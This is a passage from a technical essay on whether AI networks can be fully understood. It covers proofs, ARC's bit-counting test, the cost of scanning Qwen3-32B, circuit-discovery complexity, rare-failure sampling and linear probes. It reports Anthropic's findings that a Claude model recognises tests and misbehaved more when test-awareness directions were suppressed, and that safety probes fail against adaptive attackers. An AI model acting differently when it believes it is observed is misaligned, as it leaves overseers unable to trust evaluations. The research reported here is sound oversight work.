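The cubic proof takes about one four-millionth of the compute needed to run every input and loses less than five percentage points. The last column counts the values one would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, given the proof's assumptions. Proofs that used more of the explanation tended to leave fewer such values.

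The refinement in the table shows how understanding can improve a guarantee with the same amount of computation. Suppose the program needs the lowest possible value of *f* + *g*, where both depend on *y*. When *y* is 1, *f* is 5 and *g* is −4. When *y* is 2, *f* is 1 and *g* is 0. The sum is 1 either way. A program that minimizes each separately gets 1 + (−4) = −3, because it combines two cases that cannot occur together. If researchers know that *g* depends mainly on *y*, they can move the part that depends on *y* into *f* before minimizing, which removes most of the error.

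Gross and colleagues also compared networks. Some of their proofs treat attention scores as depending only on the size of the number attended to, which is closer to the truth for some networks than for others. The closer it was, the higher the accuracy that a proof of the same length could guarantee. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs for grading causal explanations from any source, because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

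The main obstacle is small, unexplained errors. If a hundred errors of 0.01 are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum will typically be around 0.1. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, in which case they sum to 1. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified several matrices in a one-layer network and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

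Proving a network's average accuracy also doesn't rule out a hidden trigger. A network that provably answers 95.3% of the 16.8 million inputs correctly could still fail on nearly 800,000, and a trigger could be just one of them. The proof also depends on an exact definition of a right answer, which exists for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "honest".

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a definition of full understanding that requires less than a proof. In ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), an explanation is a way to estimate how well a network performs by reasoning from its weights, without running it on samples. To judge whether an explanation is complete, the researchers count, in bits, how much about the network remains a coincidence. A coincidence as unlikely as ten coin tosses all landing heads counts as ten bits. The total includes any coincidences they had to check along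 the way. They call a network fully understood if this total is no more than the number of bits training needed to select it.

The smallest example that ARC's researchers worked through has 10 parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers. They predicted from the weights that it would be wrong about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the rate they measured. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights took 14 bits, comparing pairs of coefficients took 4, and confirming that two further pairs were almost equal took 22. The total is 40 bits, which is plausibly the amount training had to supply. The largest network the researchers believe they more or less understand in this sense has 32 parameters.

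The researchers have not fully explained a network with 432 parameters and 16 neurons that picks out the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, and some of the others track the largest number with one left out. From this idea they built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. The handmade network would pass Lillicrap and Kording's test of whether a person can write a working network without training it. But the researchers have not matched most of the trained network's neurons with neurons in the handmade one, and they still cannot estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as they can by trying it out.

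### Who has to hold the knowledge

None of these tests measures whether a person could hold the explanation in mind. The first comment under Gao's essay raised that question. Gao argues for trying to understand networks fully, but admits that "full understanding" has no fully precise definition. The commenter liked most of the research Gao defends but thought the goal was probably impossible, and considered three things it might mean.

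Complete knowledge might mean that a particular person can answer any question about the AI system without asking another system. The commenter objects that the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no human can keep it all in mind. This seems right for large language models, and few supporters of a whole-network scan would disagree, since they want a searchable account because nobody could memorise one.

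A weaker version is that a person could answer any specific question, given enough time, by looking up the relevant details. The commenter replies that to answer perfectly, the person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network makes the answer wrong, which would again require all the detail. How much this matters depends on the question. Anyone can find out how the Jane Street network responds to "vegetable dog" by running it, but to say that no text without a space would set it off, they would have to rule out every such text.

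The last possibility is that a person has good arguments that fall short of proof but are much more reliable than those less ambitious methods could provide. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this. One practical difficulty is self-repair, where other parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers have ablated, which can make an important part look useless. Another is negative heads, which are attention heads that work against the answer the network eventually gives. The commenter also asks why this goal should still be called ambitious, when it sounds like the pragmatic research that Gao contrasts with his own. That is partly a dispute about words, and a scan that produced such arguments for a whole network would be very valuable whatever the goal is called.

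A mathematician in the same discussion raised a different possibility, that every small region of possible inputs might have a good explanation while no single explanation covers them all. Someone could then look up a correct answer to each question about particular inputs without having an explanation of the whole network.

The commenter's objections are about what a human can know, but some researchers don't require a human to understand the explanation. A person can rely on the result of a cubic proof without reading its 34 million operations, as long as they trust the argument and the computer. Redwood's researchers were especially interested in uses of causal scrubbing where a program would search for explanations and test them without any person or AI understanding them. ARC is also looking for methods that work automatically at scale, and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic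 "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

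## How large the job is: weights, activations, combinations and inputs

Even a method that needs no human reader takes computation, and the amount depends on what "everything" includes. Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a convenient example because it is small enough to fit on one high-end chip. It has 64 layers, which pass along vectors of 5,120 numbers. Each layer has 25,600 neurons, for a total of about 1.64 million.

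### Weights and activations

The weights are the easy part, since they all fit on a laptop. Each neuron in this design has two sets of incoming weights and one set of outgoing weights, with 5,120 in each set, so the MLPs hold 25.2 billion weights. The attention stages add 6.0 billion. A configuration file for a 64-layer Qwen3 model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, lists a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so the two tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores hold another 1.6 billion. The total is 32.8 billion weights, or 65.5 gigabytes at two bytes each, which matches the size of the files Qwen publishes.

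Activations take up far more space than weights because the network computes new ones for every token. At two bytes per neuron, each token produces 3.3 megabytes, so 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 English words) produce as much data as all the weights. A trillion tokens would produce 3.3 exabytes, or 3.3 million terabytes.

That figure doesn't include attention. Each of the model's 4,096 attention heads computes a separate share for each position and every position before it. For a text of 1,000 tokens, these shares take up about 4 gigabytes, slightly more than the neuron activations. For a text of 40,960 tokens, the limit in the configuration file, the shares take up 6.9 terabytes, while the neuron activations take up only 134 gigabytes.

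Google has already stored activations on a scale not far below this. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders to cover every layer of two small models, and saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as computing them again. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended the work to models with up to 27 billion weights and needed about 110 petabytes. Storing Qwen's neuron activations for a trillion tokens would take 30 times as much, which would be very expensive but possible with existing disks.

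A scan may not need to store activations at all. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes training sparse autoencoders on a single chip for a model with 8 billion weights, by computing activations as needed and then discarding them. But the model has to recompute the activations whenever researchers want to train another autoencoder on them. A whole-network scan could likewise run through a large body of text once and keep, for each neuron, only the twenty passages that activate it most strongly.

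The main cost would then be running the model. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, or 66 billion in total. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second processes about 6,100 tokens a second, so a thousand such chips would need about two days for a trillion tokens. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost around $90,000, plus the cost of writing and checking the labels.

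### Getting the numbers out of the chip

At that speed, each chip also produces 20 gigabytes of neuron activations every second. Saving them requires moving them to ordinary memory over a connection much slower than those inside the chip. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, built software that copies activations into a buffer on the chip, then moves them to ordinary memory while the model keeps running. Recording at seven points in each layer made models take 0.4% to 6.8% longer to process a batch of requests.

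They then switched on all 325 recording points, including the attention shares, in a test where the model only read text and so produced activations as fast as possible. Processing took 6.7 to 8.3 times as long as normal. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. When the software skipped some requests instead of recording them all, the extra processing time in one test fell from 692% to 56%.

Adding chips doesn't change this ratio, because each new chip adds activations to send as well as a connection to send them over. Summarising the activations on the chip and sending out only the summary does help, but researchers have to choose the summary before the run. If they later want something else, they have to run the model again.

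Fast attention software never writes the individual shares to memory, so researchers have to modify it or use a slower version to record them. Most of the recording points that Yu and colleagues tested left the model's output bit-for-bit identical, but a few changed it slightly by preventing the software from merging steps of the calculation.

A more basic problem is that many researchers cannot run a large model at all. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of chip memory just to load. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets 25%. Much more capable open models were available by then.

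The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers share hardware by keeping large models loaded and running many people's experiments on the same copy. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop with NNsight, a free programming library, which records the experiment as a graph of which activations to read, what to calculate from them and which to replace. NDIF runs the graph and returns only the values that the researcher asked to save. In one example, a few lines of code set three neurons in a Llama model to 10 while it processes "The truth is the", and the model continues with a word like "lie" instead of "truth".

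The US National Science Foundation gave NDIF a $9 million grant, according to EIN Presswire's *New NSF grant targets large language models and generative AI*. The service is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts the publicly funded machines to people with a US affiliation or collaborator. Anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware. The largest model that NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists is Llama 3.1 405B, whose 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. The open model Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many, according to Latent Space (2026). A service like NDIF cannot provide access to the leading closed models.

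Better methods can also make the tools for reading activations smaller. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) used lenses, small trained tools that predict the next token from an activation partway through a network. A standard lens for vectors of 8,192 numbers needs a grid of 67 million weights. Two thin grids that compress the vector to 64 numbers and expand it again need only about a million. With savings of this kind, they trained 482 lenses across a model with 70 billion weights, whereas earlier lenses had been trained only on models of up to 20 billion. They found that the parts of the model where a behaviour is easiest to see are not always those where an intervention changes it most.

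### Pairs, triples and larger groups

So a scan has to change parts as well as read them, and changing them one at a time may not be enough. Suppose a network gives a certain answer if neuron A is active, or if B and C are both active, and all three are active on some text. Ablating any one of them leaves the answer unchanged because the other route still produces it, but ablating A and B together removes it.

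Qwen3-32B has 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons. The table shows how long it would take to ablate each neuron, pair or triple on one text of 100 tokens, at the chip speed assumed above.

| Neurons ablated together | Number of groups | Time on one chip | Time on a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 million | 7.5 hours | Under a second |
| 2 | 1.3 trillion | 700 years | 6 hours |
| 3 | 730 quadrillion | 380 million years | 380 years |

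At $2 per chip per hour, the pairs would cost about $12 million for this one text. There are about 4 × 10⁵⁵ groups of ten, and the total number of groups of all sizes has nearly half a million digits.

Some facts about pairs of neurons take much less computation to find. One chip could calculate the strength of every direct connection in about a minute by multiplying each neuron's outgoing weights by the incoming weights of every neuron in later layers. But these strengths don't show what happens to a signal that passes through attention or other neurons on the way, or which neurons can compensate if another is removed.

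### Finding a circuit without trying every group

Researchers use shortcuts instead of trying every group of components. For example, they remove one component at a time and leave it out if the behaviour barely changes. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham asked whether any shortcut could be both fast and reliable for every possible network.

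Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit sufficient if it reproduces the network's output when all other neurons are removed. In the example above, A alone is the smallest sufficient circuit. B and C together are minimal, because neither can be removed, but they are not the smallest. If an irrelevant neuron D is added to B and C, the circuit still works, and B is known to be essential to it. They call such a circuit quasi-minimal, meaning that it contains at least one neuron known to be essential and may also contain any number of unnecessary ones.

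In the table, "hard" means that no known method is fast for every network, and computer scientists generally expect that none exists. "Easy" means that the time needed grows at a manageable rate as the network grows.

| Question about a network | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most a given size? | Hard | Harder still |
| Can ablating at most a given number of neurons change the output? | Hard | Hard |
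| Can any few neurons in a given set be removed without changing the output? | Hard, but feasible if the set is small | Hard |
| Which neurons respond to every input on one list and to none on another? | Easy | Open |
| What is one quasi-minimal sufficient circuit? | Easy | Open |

The last question is easy to answer for a given input. If the neurons are removed one by one, in any order, some removal must break the behaviour, because the full network gives the right output and an empty one presumably doesn't. The neurons present just before that removal form a sufficient circuit, and the removed neuron is essential to it. By testing the halfway point and then repeatedly halving the remaining range, a program could find such a removal among 1.64 million neurons in 21 runs, but the circuit might still contain a million useless neurons.

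The hard questions stay hard even for networks with few layers. Approximating the smallest sufficient circuit is also hard, at least under the five definitions of "approximate" that Adolfi and colleagues tried. They argue that popular shortcuts tend to find quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why the results often contain superfluous parts, vary with the settings and fail on new inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports the same instability, with paraphrased prompts alone sometimes producing a markedly different circuit.

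These worst-case proofs show that any fast method would fail on some networks, but those might be networks that nobody would ever train. The same kind of proof applies to scheduling and circuit design, yet software routinely solves large practical problems in both. For given inputs, the search for a small sufficient circuit can be translated into a standard logic problem for which good software exists. The proofs also cover only multilayer perceptrons, although Adolfi and colleagues point out that transformers contain them.

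Adolfi and colleagues accept that training might produce networks with a helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far is against it, mainly because existing shortcuts perform poorly. That evidence is a little weak, since the shortcuts may just be bad ones. The later finding by Arora and colleagues that language model circuits are sparse in terms of neurons is a reason to be more hopeful. A scan also may not need to find the smallest circuit, only one that is small enough to study and does what the network does.

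Automated readers are mostly used to find out what a neuron responds to, which is one of the easy questions. The hard ones are about how neurons work together, so labelling all the parts of a network could be quick even if combining the labels is not.

### Every possible text

A circuit that works for all inputs is harder to find, because even checking a candidate means showing that no input breaks it. Gross and colleagues could run their small networks on every input, but Qwen3-32B can take any of 151,936 tokens at each position, so the number of possible texts is 151,936 to the power of the length in tokens. There are 23 billion possible texts of two tokens, 3.5 quadrillion of three, and more of 16 tokens (roughly a dozen words) than there are atoms in the observable universe.

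One chip could run every two-token text in about 44 days if it reused its work on texts with the same opening. Three tokens would take 18,000 years, and four would take 2.8 billion. Using a million chips would add only about one token to the length that could be covered. Leaving out nonsense wouldn't help much either, because even if each token had only ten sensible continuations, there would be about 10¹⁰⁰ sensible texts of 100 tokens.

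A well-funded laboratory could therefore read every weight, compute every activation for a trillion tokens and ablate each neuron separately on thousands of texts. It could perhaps test every pair of neurons on a handful of texts. No budget would be enough to test every larger group of neurons, or every text longer than a few words. Researchers have to either test a sample of these or reason about many cases at once, as in the cubic proof.

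### What a sample can show

Sampling works well for anything common. Suppose that researchers pick 10,000 passages at random from a large collection and a neuron is active in 300 of them. The standard formula for a 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the share observed and *n* the number of passages. Here it gives 3%, plus or minus about a third of a percentage point. The margin would be practically the same whether the collection held a million passages or 10¹⁰⁰, which is why the number of possible texts doesn't make sampling hopeless.

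Rare events are much harder to measure. To estimate a rate of one in a million to within 10%, researchers would need nearly 400 million passages. With fewer, they may see no cases. If something happens at a rate *p*, the chance of missing it in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or approximately *e*^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so if *n* samples contain no cases, a rate as high as about 3/*n* can't be ruled out at 95% confidence. If a model behaves well on a million random requests, its true failure rate could still be three in a million, which would mean 3,000 failures a day at a billion requests a day. The rule also assumes that the sample resembles what users will send, which is unlikely if some of them are looking for failures.

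Researchers can do better by measuring how close a model comes to a failure, because a bad answer can have a measurable chance of appearing even if it never appears in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that looks at the queries most likely to produce the behaviour and extends the pattern to untried queries using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to predict floods. The method successfully forecast how often behaviours would occur that had not occurred at all in the evaluation. The choice of curve for extending the pattern mattered a great deal, though. An alternative that moderately underestimated the chances for the most extreme queries severely underestimated how often the behaviour would occur.

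*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies a similar idea to the worst query a model will receive. If a fraction *F* of queries have a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is 1 − *F*ⁿ. Even if 99.99% of queries are below the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 new queries is above it. The researchers tested the approach on 7,725 queries, using 30% of them to predict the risks in the rest.

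Activations can also help with such estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a method for estimating the probability that a model's activations fall in the region where a rare event happens. It distinguishes this from searching for a failure, since finding one doesn't show how common failures are.

Forecasts from the most extreme queries work only if near misses look different from ordinary cases. The Jane Street network outputs 0 for a text one letter away from the right answer, just as it does for any other wrong text, so a sample of its outputs would contain nothing to extrapolate from.

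## Probes: classifiers that look for a chosen property

A sample of a model's outputs can miss something that its activations reveal, for example that the model has recognised a text as a test. To look for a chosen property inside a network, researchers usually train a probe. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation at some point in the network by a weight, adds up the results and a bias, and turns the total into a probability:

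*p* = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

The *x*s are the network's activations, while the *w*s and *b* belong to the probe. The sigmoid function σ turns a total of 0 into 50%, a large positive total into nearly 100% and a large negative one into nearly 0%. Training adjusts only the probe, not the network. Alain and Bengio introduced the method, using the activations of two image networks to predict what a picture showed, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

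### How to build one

Suppose researchers want to detect plural subjects in a network with only two activations per token. They have one plural example, with activations (2, 1) and label 1, and one singular example, with activations (0, 1) and label 0. The probe's weights and bias start at zero, so it gives both examples a 50% probability of being plural.

In each round of training, the program subtracts the probe's probability from the label, multiplies the difference by each activation, and adds the result to the matching weight. It also adds the difference to the bias. In the first round, the plural example adds 0.5 × (2, 1) = (1, 0.5) to the weights, and the singular example adds −0.5 × (0, 1) = (0, −0.5). The weights become (1, 0). The second weight stays at 0 because the second activation is the same in both examples, so its two changes cancel. The probe now gives the plural example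 an 88% probability of being plural and the singular one 50%. After another round, the weights are (1.24, −0.38), the bias is −0.38, and the probabilities are 85% and 32%. A new plural example with activations (1.5, 0.5) gets 78%, so the probe classifies it correctly at a 50% threshold.

A real probe works in the same way, but with thousands of activations. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it used live websites. At each step the model had to choose from a list of possible actions, but it sometimes made one up, such as typing into a search box that the page didn't have. Of the 2,071 actions the researchers collected from 300 sessions, 32.6% were made up. A program could label each action by checking it against the list.

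They saved the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a separate probe on each of the 28 layers. They used 1,433 actions for training, 282 for development and 356 for testing, and kept all the actions from each session in the same group so that a probe couldn't score well just by recognising a website from its training examples. At layer 18, the probe reached an AUC of 0.80 on the test actions, which means it would score a random made-up action higher than a random valid one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

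### What a high score shows

A probe's high score on new examples shows that it can extract the property from the activations, but not that the network computed the property. A network's activations usually preserve most of its input text, so a large enough probe could itself compute the property.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from the network. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then made a control task by giving each word a random label and keeping that label wherever the word appeared. "Dog", for example, might always be labelled a verb. No network would have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy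 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-neuron probe is slightly more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it memorises random labels almost as well as it learns real ones. On a harder task, predicting which word in a sentence each word depends on, a probe of this kind did slightly better with random labels than with real ones (93.0% against 92.3%). Dropout, a popular way to limit a probe by randomly switching off parts of it during training, didn't reliably help.

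Taking selectivity into account can also change which layer of a network seems to represent a property better. Linear probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is which.

These results favour small probes, but a small probe can miss a property that the network encodes in a more complicated way, so a low score from a linear probe doesn't prove that the property is absent. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but always has the same label in a control task, which may make the control much easier. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it would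 take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Using a complicated probe takes more bits, so researchers don't have to tune its size by selectivity.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut each probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. As a control, the researchers trained new probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 original probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC on one model and 0.26 on the other.

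Another check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained probes on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to tell whether sentences from film reviews were positive. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Layers with random weights still carry information about which words a text contains, and the probe itself can learn that "terrible" suggests a bad review. Probes for parts of speech did better on the real BERT than on the random copies only in the middle layers.

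Wide networks make this problem worse because they give a probe more activations to combine. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two hidden numbers through a simulated network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 neurons wide, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly. They suggest also measuring how well the activations can be predicted from the property. In a network 1,024 neurons wide, the two numbers accounted for about 20% of the variation in the activations when the weights were random, but 99% when the network had been trained to output the numbers with a penalty on large weights. The vision models they tested fell between these extremes.

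### Present in the network, or used by it

Even a property that training put into a network may have no effect on its output. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by deleting the properties their probes had found and checking whether BERT could still predict words.

To delete a property, researchers train a linear probe and remove the part of every activation vector that lies along the probe's direction. For example, if the vector is (5, 0) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the vector's strength along that direction is 5 × 0.6 = 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has zero strength along that direction. They then train a new probe on the changed vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

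In the main test, BERT could see the word it had to predict and was right 94% of the time before any deletion.

| Property deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Directions removed | Word prediction after deletion | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
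| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT clearly relies on parts of speech at this point, because deleting them does far more damage than removing random directions. Probes also find the starts of phrases easily, but deleting that information makes no difference. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations matter too, but the evidence is weaker because deleting them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing any 738 leaves very little to work with. Across the properties they tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much damage the deletion did.

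The test covers only BERT's final layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest the network may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Deleting a property can also remove others that tend to occur with it. To check for this, they gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its last step. This restored the accuracy for most properties but recovered only 74% for grammatical relations, so the deletion must have removed something else.

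The opposite experiment, steering, moves activations along a probe's direction to see whether the behaviour changes. When Aghzal and colleagues steered the website model, they corrected 85% of the made-up actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. The direction clearly affects what the model does. But it lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions, so it can't simply represent "about to make something up". Like ablation, steering can push activations to values that the network never produces by itself.

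### Probes on frontier models

Probes take very little extra compute to run because the model computes the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best were about as accurate as a separate language model given the same prompts, and used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. The researchers could also pass a prompt to the language model when the probe's score was inconclusive, which happened in about 8% of cases. This combination made fewer errors than either alone. Google now uses probes based on this work in the public versions of Gemini.

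Long prompts were the difficult part. A standard linear probe averages its score over all the tokens, so ten suspicious tokens among 10,000 hardly change the result. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so the researchers instead had one of their probes score every run of ten tokens and keep the highest score. None of their techniques did much to stop attackers who adapt to the defences.

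Companies also use probes to study information that a model represents but that doesn't appear in its output. One example is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only for that reason, the test doesn't show how it behaves otherwise. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, describes a probe for evaluation awareness. Anthropic's researchers generated prompts that presented a situation as a test, for example by including the words "this is a test", and others that described the same situation without saying so. They then subtracted the average activations for the second group from the average for the first. The result is a direction, and a high value along it suggests that the model is treating the text as a test.

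Anthropic calls the probe "somewhat noisy". Its results agreed only weakly with those of a second tool, which describes activations in words. Based on that tool's output and what the model wrote, 7.6% of the model's turns in Anthropic's behavioural tests showed evaluation awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 83.0% showed none. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work, the second tool found evaluation awareness in seven. Nobody knows the true rates, so the weak agreement could mean that the probe, the second tool or both are wrong.

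Anthropic had more confidence in cases that both tools flagged, and it describes four where the probe's reading was also in the top 5%. In one, the model was playing a shopping assistant on a fictional illegal marketplace when a user asked to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, citing the danger of nuclear proliferation, and never mentioned a test.

Anthropic also checked whether such representations affect behaviour. In an earlier version of the model, researchers suppressed three related directions, for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with users who wanted to misuse it. Suppressing directions from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and leaving it, had little effect. The model therefore seems to use this information,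 at least for some decisions. In the later system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic still reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and notes that the model does not always put it into words.

### A million probes in parallel

Running a million linear probes on one layer of Qwen3-32B would add only roughly 16% to the computation needed to run the model. Each probe needs 5,120 weights, so a million need 5.1 billion weights and about 10 billion operations per token. Training them would take more work. If each probe needed 1,400 labelled examples, as in the website study, the total would be 1.4 billion, although language models could write and label many of them.

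The more basic difficulty is that researchers have to choose each property before they can train a probe for it. If Amodei is right that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, a million probes would cover at most a thousandth of them. A hidden response to a rare phrase would be especially hard to find, because researchers would need examples containing that phrase to train the probe.

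A large bank of probes would also produce many chance findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, if researchers trained a million probes for properties that a network doesn't represent, and accepted any result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, they would get about 50,000 false findings.

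A stricter standard can fix this. Dividing 5% by a million gives a limit of one in 20 million, and a probe that is right on 60% of 1,000 evenly balanced test examples easily meets it. But a probe on a random network can also beat chance, as the film reviews showed. If researchers compare a probe with probes on *B* random networks, the smallest probability they can report is 1/(*B* + 1). That is about 1% with 100 networks, and they would need about 20 million networks to reach one in 20 million. They could use far fewer if they accepted that a fixed share of their discoveries would be false.

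Probes also raise false alarms. If each of a million probes wrongly responds to 1% of texts, each text will set off about 10,000 of them on average. Real rates can be much higher. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that on a new set of prompts, probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another. However, probes trained on a base model worked about as well on two models derived from it, even though further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees. A company might therefore not have to rebuild all its probes for every new version of a model.

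Other probes have also failed in new settings. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports that some probes that seemed to detect whether a statement is true stopped working on statements containing "not", so they may have been detecting something that only correlated with truth in the training examples. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that graded the writing of language learners lost 37.9% of their score on new collections of texts, apparently because they had relied on the language and topic. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work in which highly accurate probes relied on the format of the task.

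Superposition is another reason to expect such failures. In the small network that stores five features in two dimensions, a probe that reads along the direction of feature 1 would look perfect if tested only on texts with one feature each. But its reading is lower when features 1 and 3 are both present (0.19) than when only feature 2 is present (0.31), so any threshold that rejects feature 2 alone will also miss feature 1 when it appears with feature 3.

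*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger scale with simulated activations. The researchers trained linear probes on some combinations of concepts and tested them on others. With up to 500 concepts, the probes were right about 83% of the time on the new combinations. Sparse coding, which searches separately for each input for the few concepts that best explain the activations, was right 92% of the time. When the researchers gave it the true direction of every concept, it was right about 97% of the time, so the activations did contain the information needed to identify the concepts. With many more concepts, sparse coding could no longer learn the directions and did worse than the probes.

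No public dataset holds back combinations of concepts in ordinary text, so the same test could not be run on a real language model. On familiar kinds of text, linear probes on the small model Gemma 2 2B averaged 95.6% over eight tasks, slightly behind sparse coding (95.8%) and ahead of a sparse autoencoder. The failure on new combinations has therefore been shown only in simulations, and it may be less severe in real networks.

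Their calculation of how many dimensions a network needs can be applied to a bank of a million probes. If a network represents *d* concepts, of which *k* are active at once, a non-linear method can recover them from roughly *k* × ln(*d*/*k*) dimensions. With a million concepts and 100 active, this is 100 × ln(10,000), or about 920 dimensions. Linear probes would need around 20,000. Qwen3-32B has 5,120 dimensions, so if it does store a million concepts in this way, it has enough for the non-linear method but not for a million reliable linear probes.

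Even a perfect set of probes would show what a network represents, but not how it computes its answer. For Amodei's question about Dallas, the probes might detect "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "Austin". They would detect the same concepts if the network had memorised the answer and didn't use "Texas" to produce it. Researchers could steer each direction to find out which ones affect the answer, but they would still have to trace how the network produces and uses them.

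The website model shows how large that remaining task can be. Aghzal and colleagues could predict made-up actions before the model wrote them, and could correct most of them by steering. But when they looked for the parts of the network responsible, adjusting whole groups of attention heads and MLPs corrected at most 8.9% of the made-up actions. Other experiments showed that the list of available actions influenced the model's choice, but not which features of a particular list caused the error. When the model had chosen a valid action and the researchers removed that action from the list, the model made up a replacement only 38% of the time.

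## Dictionaries of features and maps of their connections

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few dictionary entries. Researchers don't have to choose a property in advance, but work out afterwards what each entry stands for. Of the existing tools, this one looks most like the proposed scanner.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

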